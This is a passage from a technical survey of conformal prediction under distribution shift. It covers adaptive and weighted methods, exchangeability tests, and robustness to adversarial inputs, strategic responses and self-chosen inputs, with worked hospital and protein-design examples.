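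Barber and colleagues accept that the bound is meaningless if the distances are large, and they recommend the method to users who know roughly how their data change. If the distribution drifts gradually, recent examples should get more weight. If the distance from the new case grows by at most ε for each step into the past, and an example t steps old has weight ρᵗ, with ρ below 1, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this is 2 percentage points, however long the series is. If the distribution instead changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which for ρ = 0.99 is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. A lower ρ reduces both bounds but leaves fewer examples with much weight, so the intervals tend to be wider.

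They tested these weights on electricity data from two Australian states in the late 1990s, predicting how much electricity one state transferred to the other. Full conformal prediction without weights had 85.2% coverage, against a target of 90%. With ρ = 0.99, coverage was 89.0% and the intervals were about 7% wider than without weights. Fitting the regression with the same weights gave 89.3% coverage and intervals about 7% narrower than the unweighted ones, because the model adapted to recent data. When they shuffled the data into a random order, which makes them exchangeable, all three versions had coverage between 89.9% and 90.8%. If true answers keep arriving, the user can adjust the threshold after each one instead of choosing weights in advance.

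An accurate model can also make up for a lack of exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves this for conformalized quantile regression on a time series whose distribution is constant and in which distant observations are almost independent. If the estimated quantiles approach the true ones, coverage approaches the target at nearly every input. But the user then has to trust the model, which would be unnecessary if the data were exchangeable.

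### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose the winter patients' records look exactly like those from summer, but a shortage of nursing home places delays every discharge by 20 days. The model's predictions and intervals are the same as before, so coverage falls to zero. No statistical test on the records can detect this, however many records there are, because their distribution has not changed. The hospital finds out only when it compares some intervals with actual lengths of stay.

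*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for class-conditional coverage. The result holds even if a method can use any amount of labelled data from before the shift and any number of unlabelled inputs from after it. The proof constructs two situations in which all these data are the same but the classes need different thresholds.

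Suppose there are two equally large groups of new patients. Everyone in the first group has a pulmonary embolism, and the classifier gives embolism a high probability for all of them and a low probability for everyone in the second group. Either nobody in the second group has an embolism or everybody does, and a method without new labels must produce the same lists in both cases. To reach 90% coverage for embolism if everybody has one, the method has to list embolism for at least 80% of the second group, even if it does so for everyone in the first. If nobody in the second group has one, those entries are useless.

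A method can therefore guarantee class coverage in both situations only by producing larger sets than necessary in one of them. This result doesn't apply if the user can assume enough about the shift. Under covariate shift, the relation between record and diagnosis is fixed, so the two situations cannot both be possible. Under label shift, the diagnoses become more or less common, but patients with a given diagnosis look the same as before, so separate thresholds for each diagnosis remain valid without adjustment. But the user cannot confirm either assumption from unlabelled data alone.

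### Class coverage on sketches and other shifted data

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied how much class coverage falls in practice. They used three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. They calibrated on 25,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes. Their score was the cumulative probability used in adaptive prediction sets.

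With a target of 90%, marginal coverage was about 86% for all three families, but the worst class had 0% coverage, and between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. Chance does not explain this, because in simulations where every class had exactly 90% coverage, the worst of the 1,000 classes almost always had coverage above 70%.

Marginal coverage remained fairly high because the sets contained the true class for 97% to 99% of the images that the models classified correctly. They contained it for 65% to 75% of the images that the models misclassified, so classes that the models often got wrong on sketches had low coverage. Sharma and Dutta could not identify these classes from the photographs, because a class's accuracy, coverage and average confidence on photographs were almost uncorrelated with its coverage on sketches.

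They then tried several repairs.

| Method for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch | Labels on sketches | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate class thresholds from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Thresholds for clusters of classes | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns scores using unlabelled sketches | None | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
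| Separate class thresholds from sketches | Yes | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT almost restored marginal coverage, so unlabelled data can improve average coverage even when they do nothing for the worst class. Using the models' own predictions as labels gave worse results, with marginal coverage of only 61% to 71%, because the predictions were wrong for the classes that needed correction. Raising the target to 99.9% still left the worst class with 31% coverage, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

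Only labelled sketches improved coverage for the worst class, and the remaining gap between 75% and the 90% target may be mostly due to chance. With 15 labelled sketches per class, worst-class coverage was 50% to 55%, but much of this shortfall is due to the small sample. Even without a shift, the lowest true coverage among 1,000 classes calibrated on 15 examples each would typically be about 62%, and noise in the test lowers the measured minimum further.

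Sharma and Dutta did not test weighted conformal prediction, which they note mainly targets marginal coverage. They also found low class coverage without shift. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, CLIP had 90% marginal coverage but only 18% coverage in the worst class. Larger models were more accurate on sketches, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% hardly changed.

Separate thresholds from the old data are sometimes useful. Han and colleagues compared them with a single threshold on several other shifts, including two from drawings to photographs.

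| Shift | Classes | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded movements, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Recorded movements, different data set | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Small photographs, corrupted | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
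| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

*Each arrow runs from one threshold for all classes to separate class thresholds, both calibrated before the shift. The target is 90%.*

In the last case, coverage improved for the worst class, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old thresholds that would have predicted which of these shifts the thresholds would help with.

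They therefore propose an audit with labelled examples from after the shift. The user sets a threshold for each class, high enough that, with 95% probability, every class has at least 90% coverage (α = 0.1). This requires at least 55 labelled cases per class for eight diagnoses and 101 per class for 1,000 classes. With fewer, the method has to include some classes in every prediction set. For a disease that affects 0.5% of patients, finding 55 cases takes about 11,000 new patients on average.

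With the minimum number of labels, the thresholds are finite but not tight. With 79 labels for each of the 60 movement classes, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds calibrated on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large. Han and colleagues show that if the user fixes the number of labels for each class in advance, the number needed grows in proportion to K log K/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the permitted error in each threshold. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many labels.

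## Coverage over time when nothing is assumed about the data

If a hospital learns each patient's length of stay before it predicts the next one, it can correct its intervals as it goes, without knowing how its patients have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the error rate. The target miss rate is still α, but the hospital calculates its threshold from a working error rate αₜ, which it updates after each patient:

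αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and the user chooses the step size γ. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval, and a correct interval raises the rate slightly.

Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, so the working rate falls by 0.045 after a miss and rises by 0.005 after a correct interval. The hospital keeps using its 19 calibration patients, whose two largest residuals were 3.8 and 6.5 days.

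| Patient | Working error rate | Interval around the prediction | Model's error | Miss? | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±3.8 days | 5.2 days | Yes | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±6.5 days | 2.0 days | No | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | ±6.5 days | 7.3 days | Yes | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | Every possible stay | 1.1 days | No | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | Every possible stay | 3.0 days | No | 0.025 |
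| 6 | 0.025 | Every possible stay | 0.6 days | No | 0.030 |

With 19 calibration patients, any working rate below 0.05 requires an interval that contains every possible stay, so patients 4 to 10 all get such an interval. If there are no more misses, patients 11 to 20 get intervals of ±6.5 days, and the working rate returns to 0.1 for patient 21. By then, two of the 20 intervals have missed, which is exactly 10%.

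### Why the average miss rate must approach the target

After T patients and M misses, the working rate is α₁ + γ(Tα − M). Rearranging this gives

M/T − α = (α₁ − final working rate)/(Tγ).

The working rate cannot move far. Once it is below 0, the interval contains every possible stay and cannot miss, so the rate rises. Once it is above 1, the prediction set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. Each step is shorter than γ, which keeps the rate between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

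|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

This argument involves no probability. The bound holds for any sequence of patients, even if an adversary sees each interval before choosing the length of stay. It also holds if the hospital refits its model on all past patients.

Gibbs and Candès use a step size of γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With this step size and α₁ = 0.1, the average miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 patients and within 1.8 points after 10,000. Raising the step size to 0.05 makes the bound about ten times tighter, but the working rate also moves ten times as far after every outcome.

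### What the bound permits

Misses can cluster in time. Suppose γ is 0.005 and 1,800 patients in a row are so predictable that even shrinking intervals contain their stays. The working rate then climbs from 0.1 to 1. If a shortage of nursing home places then delays every discharge, the hospital could miss about 220 stays in a row before its intervals are wide enough. Over all 2,000 or so patients, the miss rate would be only about 11%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also measures the largest coverage error in any run of 100 or 250 cases.

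Misses can fall mostly on one group, as they can with marginal coverage, because the update depends only on whether an interval missed, not on which group the case belongs to.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that an uninformative rule, which lists every answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, has an even tighter bound. After T predictions, its average miss rate is within 1/T of the target, while the bound for adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 is 181/T.

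In practice, how much coverage varies over time depends partly on the score. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of stock prices and measured coverage over two-year windows. They reported results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. When they divided the model's error by its predicted volatility, coverage with the adaptive method varied no more than chance would explain. With the undivided error, coverage varied much more, although both scores have the same long-run guarantee.

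### Late and missing answers

If a hospital predicts an interval at admission for a patient's length of stay, it has to wait until discharge to learn whether the interval was right. If it admits ten patients in that time, then after a sudden change it issues ten intervals before it learns of the first miss.

El Halabi and Brandt analyse a fixed delay of τ predictions. Each working rate depends on the outcome τ steps earlier, so the sequence splits into τ separate ones. With τ = 10, patients 1, 11, 21 and so on form one sequence, and patients 2, 12, 22 form part of another. Each sequence has the usual guarantee but gets only a tenth of the updates. If all the sequences start at the same working rate, the bound is τ times as large. For 10,000 patients, γ = 0.005 and τ = 10, it is 18 percentage points, compared with 1.8 without the delay.

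The practical harm from delayed feedback depends on how long past errors remain informative. A delay of ten steps matters little if a pattern in the errors lasts for 100 steps, but the feedback comes too late if the pattern lasts for two. In simulations, the ratio of the delay to the duration of the pattern predicted the quality of the intervals well when each error depended directly on the one before. It was a weaker predictor when only the size of the errors was predictable or when the data switched between regimes. Hospital stays pose a further problem because the longest stays, which the intervals often miss, are the last to end.

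If some outcomes are never observed, the true miss rate can stay above the target. Suppose the hospital learns the outcome for every correct interval but for only about half of the misses, and updates the working rate only when it learns an outcome. Adaptive conformal inference keeps the miss rate among known outcomes near 10%, but the true rate is about 18%, and more data will not reduce it.

Several papers from 2026 study incomplete feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, the user learns the true answer only if the prediction set contains it. The user still knows when a set has missed and can update the working rate, but doesn't know how much higher the threshold should have been. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* assumes no feedback on cases for which the user issues a set, so the user must query the answers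 to some other cases and keep the number of these queries low. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* deals with users who cannot follow up every pending case and must choose which ones to track.

### Step sizes

A small step size makes the method slow to react, and a large one makes the intervals alternate between too wide and too narrow. Under a simplified model of the shift, Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size is proportional to the square root of the typical change in the ideal working rate, but the user rarely knows the size of that change. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs the method with several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It bounds the coverage error over shorter periods, and the user doesn't need to know the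 size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adjusts past predictions instead, and keeps the long-run guarantee.

With a fixed step size, the prediction sets keep fluctuating even if the data are independent draws from one distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a version that moves the threshold itself up after each miss and down after each correct set. They prove that if the model is also fixed, coverage will be 0% infinitely often and 100% infinitely often, because a long enough run of misses or correct sets eventually occurs by chance and pushes the threshold to one extreme. Such runs can be extremely rare, but their experiment on 45,000 shuffled ImageNet photographs showed smaller swings.

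They therefore reduce the step size over time, for example as t^(−0.6). On independent data with a fixed model, the threshold then approaches the correct one, and the average miss rate still approaches the target for any sequence. But the bound on the gap between the average miss rate and the target is looser. For scores between 0 and 1, it is 5 percentage points after 10,000 cases, compared with 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05. They suggest increasing the step size again when the data seem to have shifted, because small steps also make the method slow to react to a late change.

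A very tight bound on average coverage is not desirable when the data are stable. If every interval had exactly 90% coverage, the number of misses in 10,000 cases would have a standard deviation of 30. But with γ = 0.05, adaptive conformal inference has to keep the number of misses within 19 of its target, however long it runs. It can do this only by offsetting chance variation, which makes good intervals too wide or too narrow.

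Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give an algorithm that uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running count of misses is about to break the long-run limit. If the permitted gap between long-run coverage and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, the algorithm stays within that gap on every sequence, and each set's coverage error on independent data is within a constant factor of split conformal prediction's. If the gap must shrink faster, no algorithm can avoid larger coverage errors on independent data.

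### Conformal PID control

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, aim to avoid infinite and empty prediction sets and to anticipate errors instead of only reacting to them. They base their method on PID controllers, which engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a chosen value.

The first of its three parts moves the threshold directly, so a miss widens the next interval by a fixed amount. This guarantees long-run coverage only if the scores are bounded. The second part adds a correction based on the running total of excess misses. Because this correction can grow without limit, the scores no longer need to be bounded, but infinite intervals are still possible. The third part is another model, the scorecaster, which predicts the next score from patterns such as the time of day.

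"Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction" compares its controller with adaptive conformal inference on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, with a neural network as the forecaster and a coverage target of 90%. Adaptive conformal inference had 89.9% coverage, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite, and the median width was 0.43 on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. PID control had 90.1% coverage, a median width of 0.18 and no infinite intervals. Much of this gain came from the scorecaster, which modelled daily patterns that the forecaster had missed. On data without such patterns, a scorecaster can make the intervals worse.

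Another test of PID control used four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target coverage of 80%. In one ten-week stretch during the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecast's intervals missed eight times and PID control's missed three times. The scorecaster could correct the California forecast because it also used the forecast's errors in other states. Over the whole period, the official intervals already had 82% coverage. PID control raised coverage to 86% but made the average interval 37% wider.

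### Group guarantees over time

Bastani and colleagues' method rules out alternating between full and empty sets. It divides the possible thresholds into levels and aims for the target coverage among the cases at each level, separately within each group that the user names. Empty sets would have 0% coverage at their level, and full sets at another level could not make up for them. The groups may overlap, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each new case based on everything that has happened so far.

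The permitted gap for each combination of group and level shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases in it, so rare combinations get little protection. If 500 patients in a group are spread evenly over 20 levels, each level has 25, and measured coverage at a level has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points even if every set has exactly 90% coverage. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines which other algorithms have the same kind of guarantee as adaptive conformal inference and can extend it to groups.

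### Betting against exchangeability

A hospital might prefer to keep its split conformal intervals and get a warning when its patients are no longer exchangeable. Vovk and colleagues introduced a test for this, the conformal martingale, in 2003. Whenever a patient goes home, the hospital computes a p-value, which is the share of scores so far, including that patient's, that are at least as large as that patient's. If the patients are exchangeable and the hospital breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the p-values don't follow this pattern.

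Suppose the gambler's capital grows by half whenever the p-value is below 0.5 and falls by half otherwise. If the patients are exchangeable, the expected capital stays at $1, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the probability that the capital ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and raise an alarm at $100. If patients become harder to predict and three quarters of the p-values are below 0.5, the capital typically reaches $100 after about 35 patients. The bets must depend only on the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale that uses the full data stays constant under exchangeability, so it cannot detect anything.

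*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that the gambler steadily loses money while nothing changes. After 100 ordinary patients, the gambler in this example typically has less than a millionth of a dollar and would need about 145 harder patients to reach $100. The real delay would be longer, because the harder patients' scores gradually join the comparison and make later ones look normal. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews procedures that in effect let the gambler start again. Some of them limit how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever having one.

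A change in the mix of patients can also set off the alarm, even if the hospital already corrects for it with weights. *WATCH* (2025) builds the weights into the p-values, so that the alarm responds to changes the weights do not account for, such as a new relation between records and lengths of stay.

The limit on false alarms may fail if the model keeps learning during use, because its scores may not be exchangeable even if the patients are. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies this problem in systems that monitor their own adaptation.

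An alarm does not necessarily mean that coverage has fallen, because exchangeability also breaks when errors become smaller. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. The gambler in the example would lose money if errors became smaller, so no alarm would be raised, and no bet on these p-values can reliably detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same. For example, if routine and complex patients were equally common and swapped error distributions, the distribution of the scores and overall coverage would stay the same, but routine patients would now have most of the misses.

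## Inputs that respond to the predictor

When a hospital starts to use its prediction sets, it may change the data on which their coverage depends. If it uses the sets to decide who gets a place in a rehabilitation ward, patients and their doctors have a reason to influence what goes into the record. The calibration patients had no such reason, so they are not exchangeable with the new ones. A method that updates its threshold after every outcome still keeps its coverage, but only on average over time. The repairs below give a guarantee for the next case, but only if the user knows something about how the inputs respond.

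| How use of the predictor breaks exchangeability | Repair | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters the input to mislead the model | Raise the threshold by the largest possible effect on the score | The largest alteration the attacker can make |
| People change their features to get a better decision | Calibrate on the highest score that any plausible response would produce | The range of plausible responses |
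| The system chooses its own next input | Weight the calibration scores | The probabilities with which the system chooses |
| The user looks only at cases that the prediction singles out | Calibrate on cases that the same rule would have selected | The selection rule |

### Altered inputs

The basic defence against altered inputs needs a number M that limits how far a permitted alteration can raise the score of any candidate answer:

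s(altered x, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M for every y

The user adds M, the most an alteration can raise the true answer's score, to the threshold q. The rank argument applies to the unaltered input, so the true answer's score is at most q before the alteration with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that holds, the score is at most q + M afterwards, so coverage on the altered input is also at least 1 − α.

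For the hospital with 19 calibration patients, the threshold was 3.8 days. If alterations to a record can move the predicted stay by at most one day, they change the residual by no more than that, and a threshold of 4.8 days is enough to preserve coverage. If the hospital kept the old threshold, it could be sure of covering only patients whose unaltered residual was at most 2.8 days. That is true of 15 of the 19 calibration patients, so coverage could fall to about 75%.

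M is hard to find for a neural network, because a change to an image that nobody would notice can completely change the output. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) solves this by randomised smoothing. The method replaces the score with its average over many copies of the image, each with random normal noise of standard deviation σ added to the pixels. It then converts the average to the scale of a standard normal distribution, on which 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If an alteration has length δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, it changes the converted score by at most M = δ/σ, whatever the network.

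With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, M is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.80 on the original scale rises to 0.91. If the score is one minus the probability, the set includes every class with an average probability of at least 9%, instead of 20%. More noise would make M smaller but the images harder to classify. The user can't tell which images an attacker has altered, so the higher threshold applies to all of them.

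Gendler and colleagues attacked images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90% target had coverage of only 27% to 38%. Smoothing alone raised coverage to 87% to 88%, and smoothing with the higher threshold raised it to slightly above 90%.

The permitted alterations were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about 0.002 reaches the limit of 0.125. The guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations, which would usually include a slight rotation of the image.

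### The corrected guarantee and its cost

The limit δ/σ holds for the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each image, or 64 for ImageNet, and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) points out that the guarantee is invalid in practice without such a bound, even though the method performed well in experiments. Bounding the error of each estimate separately doesn't work, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set. If each of 10,000 estimates has a 99.9% chance of being within its bound, the chance that all of them are is only about 0.005%.

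Yan and colleagues instead use the estimate itself as the score. The calibration images and the unaltered new image go through the same random procedure, so their estimates are exchangeable. Only the new image then needs allowances for sampling error, one before the alteration and one after. With 256 copies and a 99.9% probability for each allowance, each is 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These allowances are large enough to make the sets useless. A threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.916 after the first allowance, 0.970 after the correction for the attack and 1.086 after the second allowance. No score can exceed 1, so the set includes every class. With these settings, the set includes every class whenever the original threshold is above about 0.64, as happened in all of Yan and colleagues' experiments with the original scores.

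| Images | Classes | Coverage of ordinary sets under attack | Average set size with the corrected guarantee | After improvements to the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 27% | 10 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29% | 100 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 38% | 1,000 | 59.1 |

*Coverage from Gendler and colleagues, set sizes from Yan and colleagues. The target is 90%, and the score is based on one minus the probability.*

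The main improvement is to rescale the scores before smoothing so that few lie near the threshold. Raising the threshold then adds fewer extra answers to the set. The rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it would make no difference to ordinary conformal prediction, but it requires another 500 labelled examples. Yan and colleagues also built the robust calibration into the classifier's training for CIFAR-100 and used a sharper bound on the sampling error for ImageNet. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 takes more computation, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the average set from 2.3 classes to 1.8.

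*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids sampling by using neural network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output over all permitted alterations of an input. If the verifier supports it, the user can measure the size of an alteration in other ways, such as by the largest change to any single pixel. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) still uses smoothing but allows other kinds of noise. For a medical record made up of yes-or-no entries, for example, the noise can flip entries at random. Weaker guarantees assume that alterations come from a known distribution and protect against only a chosen share of them, so they don't protect against an attacker who looks for the worst alteration.

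### Corrupted calibration data

An attacker who can modify the calibration set does not need to alter new inputs. Replacing some high calibration scores with low ones lowers the threshold, which makes all later prediction sets too small.

If the attacker has changed at most c of the n calibration examples, the user can take the (k + c)-th smallest score as the threshold instead of the k-th. At least k of the k + c lowest scores belong to unchanged examples, so this threshold is at least as high as the one the unaltered data would have given, and the guarantee still holds. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and at most 20 of them changed, the hospital would use the 921st smallest score instead of the 901st. Without this correction, the attacker could lower coverage by about 2 percentage points.

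At α = 0.1, the correction works for up to 99 corrupted examples out of 1,000. If there could be 100, only a set with every possible answer is certain to keep the guarantee. At α = 0.01 the limit is nine, so a user who wants very high coverage can tolerate very little corruption. An attacker may also want to make the sets too large to be useful, and at α = 0.1, 100 corrupted examples are enough to raise the threshold as high as they like.

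The user can correct for any number of corrupted calibration examples if the attacker can alter only their inputs, and only within the permitted range. Each score then changes by at most M, so the threshold is too low by at most M, and the user can add M to it. If the attacker can also alter the new input, the user has to add 2M. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) replaces these simple corrections with tighter bounds on the worst change in the scores, which give smaller sets. Its guarantees cover changes to new inputs and to both the inputs and the labels in the calibration set.

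In each case the user has to assume a limit on what the attacker can do, and cannot confirm that limit from the data. A hospital that plans for 20 corrupted records has no guarantee if 50 are corrupted.

### People who respond to a decision rule

A university might use a model to predict which students will drop out. If it gives fewer opportunities to students whose prediction set includes "dropout", students have a reason to get that label removed. They might enrol in extra courses they don't intend to finish. The university could treat this as an attack and add M to its threshold, but M has to cover the largest change any student could make to their score, even though most students could change theirs much less.

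*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) has the user specify a family of plausible responses to the predictor. For each calibration student, the method computes the highest score the true answer would get under any of these responses. Suppose a student who later dropped out had a predicted dropout probability of 40%, which gives a score of 0.6. If the lowest probability that any response in the family would have produced is 15%, the method uses a score of 0.85 instead. The threshold is the usual k-th smallest of these worst-case scores.

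The new student's worst-case score is exchangeable with the others, so the rank argument applies. The set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α whichever response in the family the student chooses, including changing nothing if the family contains that option.

One way to construct the family comes from economics. A student with record x chooses the record x′ that gives the greatest benefit minus the cost of moving from x to x′. Varying the cost produces responses that range from no change to a full effort to mislead the model. In another version, the student repeatedly moves to the most favourable of a few nearby records, up to a set number of times.

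Csillag and colleagues tested their method on data about student dropout, spam email and online shopping, with simulated responses and a target coverage of 90%. Standard conformal prediction had coverage of 15% to 57%, which rose to between 40% and 76% when the model was retrained on data with such responses. Their method achieved 87% to 92% with either the original or the retrained model, but it produced larger sets. For the spam filter, where a set can contain at most two labels, it added about one label to the average set under one kind of response, or about 0.4 with the retrained model.

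The guarantee depends on the family of responses. In the simulations it held when people made less effort than the user had planned for, but generally not when they made more, unless the planned effort was already so great that more made little difference. Csillag and colleagues also prove that coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest one in the family. This bound is useless for responses with no randomness. If the family has a student report 21 hours of study and the student reports 22, the distance is 1, its maximum. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding some randomness to the responses in the family.

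The university sets the threshold by predicting people's responses, but those responses may depend on the threshold. The method assumes that each response is independent of the final threshold. A cautious user can include the responses people would make to every possible threshold, though this makes the prediction sets larger.

The method also assumes that the response leaves the true outcome unchanged. This holds for a student who enrols in extra courses for show, but one who starts studying harder becomes less likely to drop out. The university can also change the outcome. If it offers tutoring to everyone whose set includes "dropout", some of them will graduate because of the prediction. Predictions that change the data in this way are called performative. Csillag and colleagues leave changes in the outcome to future work. Adaptive conformal inference allows for them, but it updates from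 observed outcomes, and the university would have to wait years to learn whether each student graduated.

### Systems that choose their next input

A protein engineer measures how brightly some proteins glow, trains a model on the results and uses it to propose a protein that should glow more brightly. The new protein differs from the measured ones because the engineer chose it for its high prediction, which may be high only because the model is wrong about it. The choice also depends on the measured proteins, so the weights for ordinary covariate shift, which assume that the new input is independent of the earlier data, are not enough to guarantee coverage.

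Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The relation between a protein and its brightness stays the same, but the distribution of the new protein is a function of the data. Their solution is to imagine that the new protein has swapped places with one of the measured proteins. For measured protein i and a candidate brightness y, they train the model on all the other measured proteins plus the new one with brightness y. The weight of protein i is then proportional to

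(probability that this model would have led the engineer to propose protein i) / (probability of protein i in the original data).

The threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores, as for ordinary covariate shift, except that the weights now change with the candidate brightness. With 96 measured proteins and 111 candidate values, a direct calculation would require fitting more than 10,000 models. For some models, including ridge regression, a shortcut reduces this to 97. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid this calculation by calibrating on proteins not used in training. Once the model is fixed, the new protein is independent of the calibration proteins, and the ordinary weights are correct.

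Protein design suits this method because the engineer controls the distributions of both the measured proteins and the new one. The measured proteins often come from random mutations with known probabilities, and the engineer decides how to choose the new one. The method still requires that every protein the engineer might propose could also have appeared in the original data.

Fannjiang and colleagues used a collection of 8,192 protein variants whose brightness had all been measured, so they could check every prediction. They trained models on 96 to 384 variants and chose new ones with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). All variants are equally likely to be chosen when λ = 0, while at λ = 6 a variant is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one whose predicted brightness is 0.5 lower. Coverage of blue brightness stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded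 92.4%. But with 96 or 192 training variants and λ = 6, many intervals contained the whole range of brightness in the collection.

The width of the intervals can help the engineer decide how far to trust the model. For red brightness, the predictions kept rising with λ, so an engineer who looked only at them would have had no reason to stop increasing it. Above λ = 2, however, the whole interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of a known parent protein.

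In another experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues aimed to design proteins for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They calibrated on 10,000 separate sequences, and coverage was again close to 90%. At the highest setting of λ, more than 17% of the designed proteins had an infinite prediction set, which contains the true value only because it excludes no values.

A system that repeats the process, adding each new result to its data before it chooses again, creates a longer chain of dependence. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, give weights that work for any joint distribution with a density f. Suppose someone knows the values of all n + 1 cases but not their order. The probability that case i came last is

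(sum of f over all orders in which i is last) / (sum of f over all orders).

Using these probabilities as weights gives coverage of at least 1 − α. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering of the data has the same density, so each weight equals 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction.

The paper's general result is less practical than its title suggests. Twenty cases can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and the user has to know f. Someone who knew f could calculate the distribution of the next answer directly and wouldn't need conformal prediction. The result is more useful when a system chooses its inputs but the relation between input and answer doesn't change. That relation then cancels, as it does for an ordinary covariate shift, leaving only the probabilities of choosing each input, which the system's designers may know.

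The calculation is still long because, with 100 random cases at the start and three chosen ones, including the one to predict, there are about a million possibilities for which cases were chosen and in what order. Prinster and colleagues derive practical algorithms for such systems. They report that these kept their coverage in simulated protein design and active learning, where a model picks the examples it will learn from, while leading alternatives did not.

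AI systems can also change one another's inputs. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets on language models answering alone. Coverage fell from 90% to about 74% in a test where the models read other agents' answers.

### Cases selected because of the prediction

Even if nobody changes an input, users can lose coverage by choosing which predictions to act on. Suppose a doctor acts at once when a patient's prediction set contains a single diagnosis and orders more tests otherwise. If 60% of patients get a single diagnosis, with 85% coverage, and the other 40% get longer lists, with 97.5% coverage, marginal coverage is 90%. But the doctor acts on the wrong diagnosis for 15% of the patients with a single one. What the doctor needs is coverage among the selected patients:

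P(Y ∈ C(X) | the rule selects this patient) ≥ 1 − α

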